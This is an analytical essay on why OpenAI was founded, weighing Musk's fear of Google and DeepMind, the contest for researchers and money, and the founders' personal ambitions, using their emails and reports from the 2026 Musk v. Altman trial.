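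Musk replied that the draft sounded good, "assuming adjustments for neutrality vs being YC-centric", apparently taking neutrality to mean distance from Altman's firm. In the same message he called for a much larger funding figure so that the founders would not sound hopeless beside Google or Facebook. Here he treated Google, like Facebook, simply as a big spender. Musk may have been deeply afraid of DeepMind that week, but he could also think about Google as any founder thinks about a richer competitor.

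### Did the announcement name Google?

OpenAI's launch announcement of 11 December (OpenAI, 2015) mentioned neither Google nor DeepMind. The closest it came was a remark that, once human-level AI was within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Readers could infer that Google or DeepMind might not do so.

The founders had come closer to naming the problem three days earlier. In his draft of the opening, Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". Altman's version said AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". In the published text, this warning became a wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute on the day of the announcement, ends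 that phrase with "as is possible safely". OpenAI most likely removed "safely" from its own page later, which would be surprising given its aims.

The omission of Google from the announcement is weak evidence of what the founders feared. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top researchers, many of whom worked at Google. Sutskever had only just agreed to leave the company. Accusing Google of endangering the world would have been a poor way to recruit its employees, even if the founders sincerely believed it.

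Musk was more combative with his own side. That afternoon he told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well". Even then he used the plural and did not name the organizations.

### Musk after the launch

Within three weeks the founders had to defend their idea of openness. In January 2016 someone, whom The Verge identifies as Hassabis, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and was "actually very dangerous". The message linked to a Slate Star Codex blog post. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders.

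Sutskever summarised the worry fairly. If AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware use OpenAI's work to build the unsafe kind. He accepted much of this. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open", and that everyone should benefit from AI even if OpenAI did not share the science. He still thought sharing everything was right for the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

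Musk had offered "Freemind" as the opposite of DeepMind's approach, but the two approaches had turned out to be rather similar, since both laboratories now expected to keep dangerous discoveries to themselves. They still differed in who would own the result and who would decide when to share it. Musk's objection therefore makes sense if he mainly feared Google's control, and much less sense if he mainly believed in giving powerful AI to everyone.

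The strongest messages date from February. On the 19th, Musk told Sutskever that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year, and that within two or three years it would probably pass 10%, though perhaps not 50%. He apparently meant something like AGI, because earlier in the same email he had complained that researchers were taking too long to work out how a machine could form concepts, which didn't "sound super hard" to him. A year earlier, Altman had thought that superhuman AI was probably decades away. Musk was assigning a lot of probability to one company because of its resources. DeepMind did not build AGI by 2019, but that doesn't refute an estimate between 10% and 50%.

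Two days later Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new researchers, and Musk told him to go higher. Without the best people, Musk wrote, OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if they won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024) concludes from the emails that such concerns drove Musk "from the outset", and quotes his message about stress. But Musk wrote that message ten weeks after the launch and about a month after DeepMind announced that its program had beaten a professional Go player. That news could have turned a mild worry into a severe one. The Freemind exchange in November supports The Decoder's conclusion better. Its phrase "one ring to rule them all" is almost the same as "one mind to rule the world" in the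 later message, so Musk's objection to DeepMind had not changed, although he may have become more frightened.

Musk also acted on his stated fear. He raised pay to keep up with DeepMind and, according to The Verge, agreed that same month to contribute $20 million a year for three years, after Altman warned that costs had grown partly because of how fast Musk wanted to expand. Musk may have exaggerated his stress to hurry his employees, but the $60 million pledge makes that less likely. He had given about half of the money by August 2017, when he began withholding his quarterly donations.

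In April, a New York Times columnist's assistant asked Musk to respond to Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who had called fears like Musk's "hysterical". Musk wrote to his chief of staff that a powerful technology can always do both good and harm, so it was wise to ensure that AI's power was widely distributed and that no single company or person controlled it. "That is why we created OpenAI", he added. He was writing for publication and did not name Google. The same principle was behind "Freemind", but it applies equally to control by Facebook or by Musk himself.

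He seems to have noticed that. The same month, he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for an early supercomputer, and in the request he described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

AP reports that Musk testified at the trial that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which he said had cornered the money, the computers and the talent. That exaggerates Google's position, and he had a strong incentive to say it in court. But his testimony is close to what he wrote privately in 2015 and 2016, so it is probably right about the motive.

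### Brockman and Sutskever

In his reply of 19 February, Sutskever showed none of Musk's urgency and ignored the estimate of DeepMind's chances. He told Musk that solving "concepts" would not produce AI by itself, because researchers also had to work out how machines could learn without labelled examples, transfer learning between tasks, and keep learning throughout their lives. They were also "doing pretty badly with language". By listing these problems, he implied that DeepMind was not about to finish. He thought OpenAI could get a respectable result within six to nine months, but that one that changed the field would take longer and carry more risk. OpenAI published this exchange with parts of Musk's side blacked out, so Sutskever may have been answering something we can't see.

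He had recently worked at Google and knew its researchers, so his calm deserves some weight. But he could have thought AGI was distant and still not wanted Google to own it.

Brockman was friendly towards Google even after the launch. In May 2016 he told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak with him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that it was wrong to keep any AI secret. Brockman planned to reassure them. He wrote that he had no problem with companies keeping their technology proprietary, and that OpenAI might earn money itself one day. Musk wanted to know who had called. Brockman's attitude fits his talk of a "neutral group" the previous November, and Musk seems unlikely to have offered Google the same reassurance.

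Internal Tech Emails shows that in September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they shared his concern that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk the power to become a dictator. They were trying to talk him out of demanding control, and people in that position usually begin with something the other person already believes. The remark is fair evidence of what they thought in 2017 but poor evidence of why they joined in 2015. Brockman testified that his first goal had always been OpenAI's mission, but he was a defendant accused of abandoning that mission and had reason to say so.

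### Was Altman telling Musk what he wanted to hear?

Musk's charge that Altman mirrored his views is hard to dismiss when it comes to Google. In the released emails, Altman first mentioned Google when he wanted Musk's help, and he didn't explain why he preferred someone other than Google, as he might have if Musk had needed convincing.

Altman kept raising the subject with Musk for years. In March 2019, a year after Musk left OpenAI's board, Altman wanted him to check the wording of an announcement about the company's new profit-making structure. He texted Musk that he also had "some mild Demis updates to share", and Musk agreed to talk.

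This pattern partly reflects which documents were released. Lawyers collected them for a dispute between Musk and OpenAI, so most of Altman's released messages from 2015 are to Musk. No email has appeared in which Altman worried about Google to a friend who didn't care about it, or told a donor that Google was no problem. Either would do much to show whether his worry was sincere.

Altman made his major request to Musk in the June plan. He asked for Musk's time, help with recruiting and at least public support, but he did not mention Google. If he had been deliberately exploiting Musk's fear, he might have brought up the company there, though perhaps he had said enough in person by then. The omission also slightly weakens the view that fear of Google drove Altman himself, since nothing in the plan suggests that he thought much about the company when he designed the laboratory.

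Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman* suggests another way Google could have shaped Altman's plans. Hao argued that Altman wanted a research laboratory that would attract a lot of attention, and that he made it a nonprofit because he was late to the field and could not compete on capital. In this account, Google matters because it had a long head start, and the nonprofit was a way to compete with it. Altman's first email fits this reading about as well as the reading that he was sincere, since he proposed in a single sentence to recruit many of the best people and to give the technology to the world.

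Altman may also have sincerely picked up the worry about Google from Musk. The two had toured the SpaceX factory together, and Hao quotes Altman's later recollection of the certainty on Musk's face when he talked about sending rockets to Mars. Altman left thinking "that's the benchmark for what conviction looks like". A younger man who admired Musk that much could have adopted his opinion of Google without scheming, though to an outsider this would look the same as flattery.

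I think Altman most likely believed what he wrote and also chose it with Musk in mind. People selling an idea normally do both, and we can't tell from the emails how much each mattered. But the common account, that fear of Google drove the decision, doesn't depend entirely on Altman's sincerity. Even if he raised Google only because he expected the name to persuade Musk, he thought fear of Google was the way to get a laboratory started.

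## How much did the contest for researchers and money drive the founding?

In the surviving emails from autumn 2015, the founders wrote more about hiring and funding than about the danger of Google, which they mentioned mostly as a company with more researchers and money. They may have wanted an outstanding laboratory for its own sake, with Google simply their richest competitor for staff, or they may have wanted researchers and money because they couldn't stop Google without them. The contest for researchers explains much of the laboratory's form, including its pay, the unusual stock it offered staff and the billion dollars in funding it announced. It explains little about why Musk wanted a laboratory at all, though it probably explains more about why Altman and Brockman did.

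### An announcement for recruits

On 8 December 2015, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening. He wrote that it was "super important" to get the opening right because everyone would read it and the press would mostly quote it. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent", he wrote, and he wasn't sure Brockman totally understood this.

That was unfair to Brockman, who had told Musk on 22 November that the message mainly had to appeal to researchers, or at least to those the founders wanted to hire. Musk himself had wanted a post aimed more at the general public, with a longer version for recruits linked at the end. Sixteen days later he had adopted Brockman's view but seemed to think Brockman didn't share it.

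Musk warned in his draft that the outcome was uncertain and that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". He hoped the goal and the structure would matter most to the best people in the field. Altman rewrote other parts of the draft within about an hour but kept this passage. Admitting to low pay can help an employer who can't match his rivals anyway, because people who still apply probably care about the mission, though they may also be rich already or expect to make the money back later.

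Musk was describing the purpose of a press release, so his remark doesn't show why he wanted to hire the researchers. The laboratory would have needed them whether it was founded to stop Google or to win prizes.

### Counteroffers on launch day

On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the main annual conference on neural networks, and asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

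Musk replied by asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". He offered to call anyone who seemed unsure and said that this was his "absolute top priority 24/7". At 12:15 Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word. The founders planned to announce him as research director at 1:30.

Altman was passing on hearsay, and no released email shows what DeepMind later offered the team. He also had a reason to make the threat sound serious, since he was asking a major donor to agree to higher spending. But Google certainly fought for Sutskever. Two months later, Brockman was still worrying about the numbers Google "threw at Ilya".

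The day after the launch, the founders raised the team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. They asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers and trust the laboratory to look after them. If all eight people Musk had congratulated the previous afternoon received the raise, it cost $800,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the $1 billion the founders had just announced.

The raise was cheap, so it is weak evidence of any fear about AGI. It shows that the founders took DeepMind seriously as a rival employer. They would probably have done the same if Facebook's recruiters had been pressuring people at the conference.

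In his last message to Musk before the launch, Altman said that the recruits felt great and were saying things like "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. If he quoted them fairly, at least some recruits saw a moral difference between the two laboratories. But Musk was the person most likely to enjoy hearing this, so Altman may have exaggerated.

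### Google's $6 million

Sutskever had studied under Hinton and joined Google in 2013. On 11 May 2026 he confirmed in court that he had turned down $6 million when he left Google, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Observer calls the sum a salary, while *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, another report of the trial, calls it annual compensation, which may have included stock.

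It is less clear what the founders offered Sutskever. In November, Brockman was sending recruits a template with a salary of $175,000. By February he was listing Sutskever, himself and Trevor Blackwell as "special cases", without giving their terms. Even ten times the template salary would have been less than a third of Google's offer. But the founders could offer Sutskever things that Google probably would not, including the job of directing all the research and, in Altman's plan of 20 November, one of the first three board seats.

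Musk has called Sutskever's recruitment "the linchpin" of OpenAI's success. Dawn reports his testimony that he recruited Sutskever while Google's founders, Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. The emails suggest that Musk shared the work, since Brockman was sending out the offers and, on the day of the launch, Musk had to ask Altman for Sutskever's answer. Still, Musk's backing may have mattered as much as any personal appeal, because a researcher giving up millions of dollars would want to know that somebody rich stood behind the laboratory.

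### What other companies paid

On 21 February 2016, Brockman asked Musk for guidance on the first full-time offers since the launch. He listed what competitors were paying. The table compares those figures with OpenAI's own.

| Employer | Person | Yearly pay or offer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the launch | Founding team | $175,000 |
| OpenAI, from the day after the launch | Founding team | $275,000, plus 0.25% of YC's stock |
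| OpenAI, February 2016 | New recruits | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| DeepMind | "John", probably the founding researcher John Schulman | $250,000 in all |
| Google | Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Apple | Several people | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |
| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook | Wojciech Zaremba, a founding researcher | About $1.25 million |

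Most of these figures reached Brockman through the candidates, who had a reason to round up. Facebook made its offer to Zaremba verbally and never put it in a letter. But even with a third taken off every competing figure, Facebook was still paying far more than OpenAI.

DeepMind's offer was the lowest on the list. The recipient, who may have been Schulman, thought he could easily get DeepMind up to $300,000, but that was only $25,000 more than OpenAI was now paying its founding team. This is a single case, so DeepMind may have offered other people more. Still, if the founders had cared only about competing for staff, Facebook would have been the company to worry about.

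Tulloch was very close to accepting, but he was unhappy about the size of the pay cut, from $800,000 to about $300,000. Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered the best person at Google Brain, Google's other AI group, said that money was not his main concern but that he wanted to be able to buy a house near San Francisco. On the founding team's terms, his cash pay would have risen by $110,000, but he would have given up $600,000 a year in Google stock. Brockman also worried about intern pay. OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month, compared with roughly $11,000 at Google, and he thought he might have lost a candidate over the difference.

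### Why a nonprofit offered stock

A nonprofit has no shares to give its staff, which is a serious handicap when competitors pay mostly in shares. Stock made up 78% of Goodfellow's pay at Google. To make up for this, the founders gave staff stock in other companies.

In June, Altman had proposed giving the researchers competitive salaries and YC equity, in effect a small slice of the many startups YC had invested in. He argued that this would remove some of the conflict of interest because their financial gain would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Someone who owns shares in an AI company gets richer if it releases a profitable system early, even if another year of testing would be wise, while a YC shareholder gains very little from that. The proposal improved on his first email in May, which promised "startup-like compensation if it works" and would have tied pay to the success of the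 AI.

Musk was sceptical at first, writing on 20 November that YC stock combined with a salary from a nonprofit "muddies the alignment of incentives". This was one of several disagreements about the laboratory's legal form. But in another exchange that month he suggested a cash salary with bonuses that employees could convert into YC or SpaceX stock. "I can pretty much do what I want on the SpaceX side", he explained, because the company was private. He also offered the laboratory sensor data from Tesla's cars, in amounts he said no other company could come close to matching.

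In rough outline, the scheme by February gave new recruits a bonus of $125,000 a year, which a performance review could reduce to nothing or raise well above that. Recruits could take it in cash or stock. For those who chose YC stock, $125,000 bought 0.12% of the firm, which Brockman expected to be worth about $750,000 when employees could sell, eight years later. To compare this with cash, he took off 20% for each year of waiting, which left about 17% of the total (0.8⁸), or roughly $125,000. Brockman noted that the larger number "sounds a lot more impressive", though he admitted that the stock was hard to value exactly. At the same rate, the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000 at the time, or a little over $1.5 million in eight years.

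The arrangement helped recruiting because YC and Musk could narrow the pay gap with Facebook and Google without spending the laboratory's donations. It also let the founders say that nobody would own the AI, which neither Google nor Facebook could say. The promise to publish also helped, since researchers build their reputations on their papers.

But the stock came with conflicts of interest. An employee who has to wait years to sell SpaceX shares has a reason to stay on good terms with Musk, and YC stock gives him a similar reason to stay on good terms with Altman. It is unclear how much this mattered. The founding team could also switch to the new kind of bonus, but Brockman didn't know whether anyone had.

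It is unclear from Altman's first email whether the founders chose a nonprofit out of sincere idealism or merely to attract staff. The email contains both the principle that the technology should belong to the world and the plan for paying people well, so both ideas were there from the start.

### From $100 million to $1 billion

According to The Verge, Altman wrote to Musk in October 2015 suggesting that they start with a $100 million commitment from Musk, and asked him for a further $30 million over five years. Altman hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down next week", and he expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Musk wanted to discuss governance before naming a sum, because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

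The Verge may have misread the request. OpenAI (2024) says Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million in all, and by late November that was also the figure for the whole laboratory. So the $30 million was probably meant to be Musk's share of that total. If so, Altman was asking him for $6 million a year toward running the whole laboratory, the same amount Google reportedly offered Sutskever alone.

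On 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google's and Facebook's spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

Musk chose the $1 billion figure for its effect on an audience rather than by adding up the laboratory's expected costs. Eight people on $275,000 cost $2.2 million a year, and although computers and offices added to that, OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. A researcher thinking of leaving a safe job at Google would want to know whether the new laboratory would still exist in three years, and a billion dollars would have been reassuring.

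The real budget was much smaller than $1 billion. In February 2016, Altman warned Musk that costs had grown, partly because of "the salaries in the field". Musk pledged $20 million a year for three years, Altman was to give $10 million a year, and other donors were to give $5 million a year. If all of them paid for three years, the total would be $105 million. Ten weeks after the launch, the founders were again planning around roughly the sum that Musk had thought sounded hopeless.

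### What the donors gave

Musk's money was slow to arrive. The list of his gifts disclosed at the trial begins in May 2016, five months after the launch. That July, Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, told him that the first quarterly payment had not gone out as planned because OpenAI had no legal entity that could receive it. "So I haven't sent anything to OpenAI?" Musk wrote. "My credibility is at stake here." Birchall replied that the money had since gone through a nonprofit connected to YC.

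For years Musk gave different accounts of how much he had given OpenAI. In 2023 he posted that he had donated the first $100 million, then told CNBC that it was "on the order of $50 million". The Tribune reported that TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him with certainty in tax filings. Three years later, he testified under oath. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly asking whether he had come anywhere near $1 billion, until the judge told him to answer. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million", Musk said. He argued that his reputation and ideas also had value, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) takes its title from his admission that he had made the original promise.

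Reporters struggled to trace Musk's money partly because he gave largely through donor-advised funds. Donors to these charitable accounts take a tax deduction immediately but can afterwards only recommend where the money should go. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had therefore made no cash donations to it, since the funds and YC legally owned the money when they passed it on. That argument concerned who may sue, and doesn't change the fact that the money for the laboratory came from Musk.

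OpenAI's lawyers also said that its tax filings show about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. Musk's $38 million is 29% of that. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI said that he had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million, which would make his share less than a third.

Donors gave about 13% of the $1 billion announced, including just under 4% from Musk. If we hold him to his promise to cover whatever others did not provide, he owed about $905 million and paid 4% of it. But the promise had no deadline, and he left the board in 2018 after losing confidence in his co-founders. He had also given rather more than the $30 million that Altman seems to have asked for.

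A share of 29% understates Musk's importance at the start. Birchall counted gifts of $15.4 million in 2016 and another $16 million by August 2017. OpenAI's tax returns show revenue of only about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017. Musk's gifts for 2016 exceed that year's revenue, presumably because some of his money was still with YC's nonprofit or went directly to rent. He seems to have supplied roughly two-thirds of the money in the first two years, but about 8% from 2018 to 2020. He said in court that he had provided "all of the initial funding", which is an exaggeration, though not a large one for the first year.

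OpenAI was in financial trouble when Musk stopped his quarterly donations in 2017. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports Altman's testimony that the founders were running it "on a shoestring" and that in 2018 they raised just under $50 million against a goal of $100 million. The large donors included the foundations of Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz, video game developer Gabe Newell, Amazon's cloud business, and Alameda Research, the trading firm of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

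In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI computing that listed at $60 million for $10 million. The $50 million discount, spread over three years, was worth more on paper than all the cash Musk ever gave. Musk disliked the original terms, which would have required OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products, and accepted only after Microsoft dropped them. Altman had also been negotiating with Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon competed with Google in cloud computing and were willing to subsidise a laboratory that competed with it in AI, although both also wanted the publicity.

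### Was the contest really about Google?

Musk testified that he wanted a counterpoint to Google, which he said had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). If so, opposing Google meant hiring researchers and raising money, so his testimony doesn't separate the two motives.

We can check this because the two explanations predict different behaviour. People who want researchers and money for their own sake would worry most about whichever competitor pays best, value a hire from Facebook as much as an equally good one from Google, and be content with a laboratory that does excellent work, even if Google's is bigger. People who mainly want to stop Google would worry about DeepMind more than its pay offers justify, spend more when DeepMind does well, and lose interest in a laboratory that can't keep up, however good its research.

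Much of the evidence fits both explanations, because so many of the best people worked for Google. Brockman told Musk that Goodfellow, at Google Brain, and Alex Graves, whom he called "a DeepMind loyalist", stood out among the scientists OpenAI had not hired. Anyone recruiting purely on ability would have tried to hire people from Google.

Brockman's own messages suggest that he was trying to build a good laboratory. His February email lists DeepMind as one of several employers, with a salary. He noted that Google would fight to keep Goodfellow, but treated this only as a difficulty. Someone trying to hold Google back would also have seen an advantage in Google losing its best person at Brain, but Brockman did not mention this.

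Altman's motives are harder to determine. In June he proposed to start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building. That seems far too small to challenge Google, but it might have seemed enough to the founders, who believed at the time that a few exceptional researchers mattered more than large clusters of computers. His hope of getting money from Zuckerberg is more informative. Facebook was one of the few companies that might itself have built AGI, so someone who feared corporate control in general would have hesitated to take its founder's money. Altman might have wanted it because he was worried about Google in particular, or simply because Zuckerberg was rich.

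If good researchers had been plentiful and cheap in 2015, the founders would not have needed the billion-dollar headline, the YC stock or the raise that followed the launch, but every reason Altman gave in May for wanting a laboratory would still have applied. If Google had never bought DeepMind, and Facebook had still been paying $1 million for a good researcher, Altman might well have started something at YC anyway, but Musk would have had much less reason to pay for it.

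Musk's behaviour matches the predictions for someone trying to stop Google. When Brockman showed him a list on which Facebook and Apple paid far more than DeepMind, he named only DeepMind in his reply. He agreed to the $60 million in the month after DeepMind announced its victory at Go. He no longer cared much about OpenAI once he doubted it could compete with Google. In November 2018 he told Newell he had lost confidence that OpenAI could "muster the resources to serve as an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind", so he would try to build one at Tesla instead.

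Fear of DeepMind less easily explains why Musk hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, to run Tesla's computer vision work in June 2017, while Musk was still OpenAI's co-chair. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", he wrote, "but it had to be done". He had told colleagues the previous December that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up with DeepMind, so he may already have thought that Karpathy would be more use against Google at Tesla. But by his own account OpenAI would lose without the best people, and he was moving one of them to a company he controlled.

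## Was personal ambition a stronger motive than fear?

Musk may have hired Karpathy away from OpenAI to Tesla because he feared Google and trusted only himself to stop it, or because he wanted the best AI team for himself. Altman's behaviour raises a similar doubt, as does Brockman's by 2017. Ambition can mean wanting to get rich, wanting power over AGI or wanting the credit for building it. In 2015 the founders wrote much about who would have power over AGI and almost nothing about getting rich from it themselves.

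### Who would decide how to use AGI?

In his June plan, Altman proposed five people to govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their foundation would use the technology "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious how to do that, he wrote, "the 5 of us would decide", according to The Verge.

The right use of the technology would rarely have been obvious, since sensible people disagree about whether to sell a powerful technology to an army or give it free to poor countries. The five members of the proposed board would therefore have had enormous power if the lab had succeeded. All of them had made their names in technology companies, and none was an AI researcher. Altman also thought that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the board, which would have left the person closest to the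 work without a vote.

Altman's plan for the foundation suggests that he wanted to be one of the few people who mattered. He was 30, and a seat beside Gates and Musk would have raised his standing considerably, though most people who draft such a plan include themselves. Someone who wanted to control AGI alone would not have given himself only one vote in five, among people rich enough not to need his approval.

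The group soon shrank. In October, Altman suggested that he and Musk start as the only two members of a "Safety Board", which would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Three more people might join over the following year. His plan of 20 November had three directors, Musk, Altman and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were no longer on the list, probably because they had not committed, since Altman had still been pursuing Gates in October. The founders would now choose the people who were supposed to check them. The November plan was better in one respect, because the bylaws and the researchers' contracts would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

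In October, Musk insisted on settling governance before he paid, as any careful donor might have. He called it "critical", and he had learned why from his stake in DeepMind. If he feared that the wrong person would control AGI, governance was the main thing he was paying for.

Musk's messages contain little sign that he wanted fame from the project. In November he wrote that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", because he couldn't be lukewarm. He evidently hadn't planned on a public role and saw it as a burden. His reluctance could have been feigned, but Altman had been asking for his public support since June because it would help with recruiting.

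By the following summer Musk was behaving more like an owner. When Birchall, his money manager, told him that Altman still had to sign the lease on OpenAI's San Francisco office, Musk replied, "I don't want Sam on the lease". Musk was personally liable for the rent, and he wanted everyone to treat the place as a Musk Foundation building that would house OpenAI, his brain-implant company Neuralink and perhaps some SpaceX or Tesla staff. A month later he admitted that he'd had very little time to think about OpenAI, but worried that YC, Altman's firm, was managing it as an extension of itself.

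### The negotiations of 2017

In the summer of 2017 the founders concluded that donations would not pay for the computing they needed. They began to discuss a for-profit company, which would give them shares to divide for the first time.

OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. OpenAI chose which messages to publish, but they support much of this. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board, was the main go-between. In late August she told him that Brockman and Sutskever would let him have more control if he gave the company more time. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to go start a company.

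In September, Birchall sent Musk a cap table, a list of who would own what. Musk would have 51.20%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, leaving nearly 16%, some of it reserved for employees. Birchall described it as the version that "Ilya and Greg are proposing", and Brockman testified that he and Sutskever did propose it, according to Local News Matters. OpenAI's account, in which Musk demanded a majority and his co-founders refused, omits that two of them had proposed giving him one. They were probably conceding to Musk, because Brockman and Zilis had already texted about how firm he seemed about wanting 50% to 60%.

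On 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which he would have the right to appoint four directors and the other three founders would have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 members, or perhaps 16 if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world. With 16 members, his share of the votes would fall from 57% to 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level.

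The weak point was Musk's rule for adding directors, which required all but one of the existing members to agree to each new person. Any two members could block a candidate, so his four appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked, and his control would have changed quickly only if he let it. He may not have noticed this, as he wrote that he was "super tired" and didn't want to overcomplicate things. The same rule would have protected the other founders from a board packed with his friends. He also wrote that if everyone they had asked to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose", which someone planning to keep control permanently would be unlikely to volunteer.

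Two days later, on Musk's instructions, Birchall registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

### The email of 20 September

The talks collapsed within the week. On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email signed by himself and Brockman. They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up shares and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they had noticed that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he also said he hated being one. They feared that he would end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time.

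They then told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals.

This email is the best early evidence that personal ambition drove Altman. Brockman and Sutskever had worked closely with him for almost two years, had no lawsuit to win, and were writing to him directly. But they raised his ambition as a question, and they also praised him for standing his ground about long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore it. He had a selfish reason to do so, since he wanted the job that Musk was demanding, but he was also right.

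They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions, and that they had not pushed on control because they thought their shares were good enough.

Musk answered nine minutes later, leaving himself little time to consider whether he might become a dictator. He told them to do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would not fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he would be "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for their startup.

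### Brockman's diary

In January 2026, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, she quoted at length from Brockman's private notes, which Musk's side called a diary (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). In an entry that she dates to September 2017 and Local News Matters dates to August, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

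The question was more realistic than it sounds. Brockman's 11.01% stake in the cap table would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion, ignoring dilution by later investors.

By 6 November Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they remained committed to the nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were a "b-corp", a company with a public purpose, three months later, "then it was a lie". He wrote that the true answer was that they wanted Musk out. He also thought it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit from him". Days later he wrote that it would be nice to be making the billions.

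Brockman had no reason to flatter himself in a diary, so we should believe that he wanted money in 2017 and felt guilty about misleading Musk. But the judge had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk at that stage, and she quoted the passages that helped his case. Even in those passages, Brockman listed the ability to choose ahead of the economics. The diary is mainly evidence about Brockman. Its "we" often seems to include Altman or Sutskever, but that is weak evidence of what either of them wanted.

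### What the founders said in court

Brockman testified that by $1 billion he had meant an outcome that would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Questioned by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, he agreed that he had put no money into the for-profit company and that his stake was now worth close to $30 billion. Molo asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not. This probably hurt him with the jury, but his wealth in 2026 isn't evidence of what he expected in 2015, when he was sending out offer letters for $175,000.

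Brockman also described Musk storming out of a meeting in 2017 after the others refused him absolute control. TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying he really thought Musk would hit him. The emails already show that Musk wanted control, so the story mainly adds evidence of how badly he wanted it, and Brockman had a reason to make him look frightening.

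Altman denied that he had stolen a charity. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports his argument that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said Musk was motivated by sour grapes and wanted to damage a competitor. Like Musk's charge that the others had enriched themselves, this accusation concerns what happened after the founding.

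Musk and Brockman also competed for credit for building the team, at least by 2026. Musk had claimed a central role in recruiting Sutskever. Brockman testified that Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, and that Brockman got the final yes in a last-minute text message. Brockman's account fits Altman's email to Musk on launch day.

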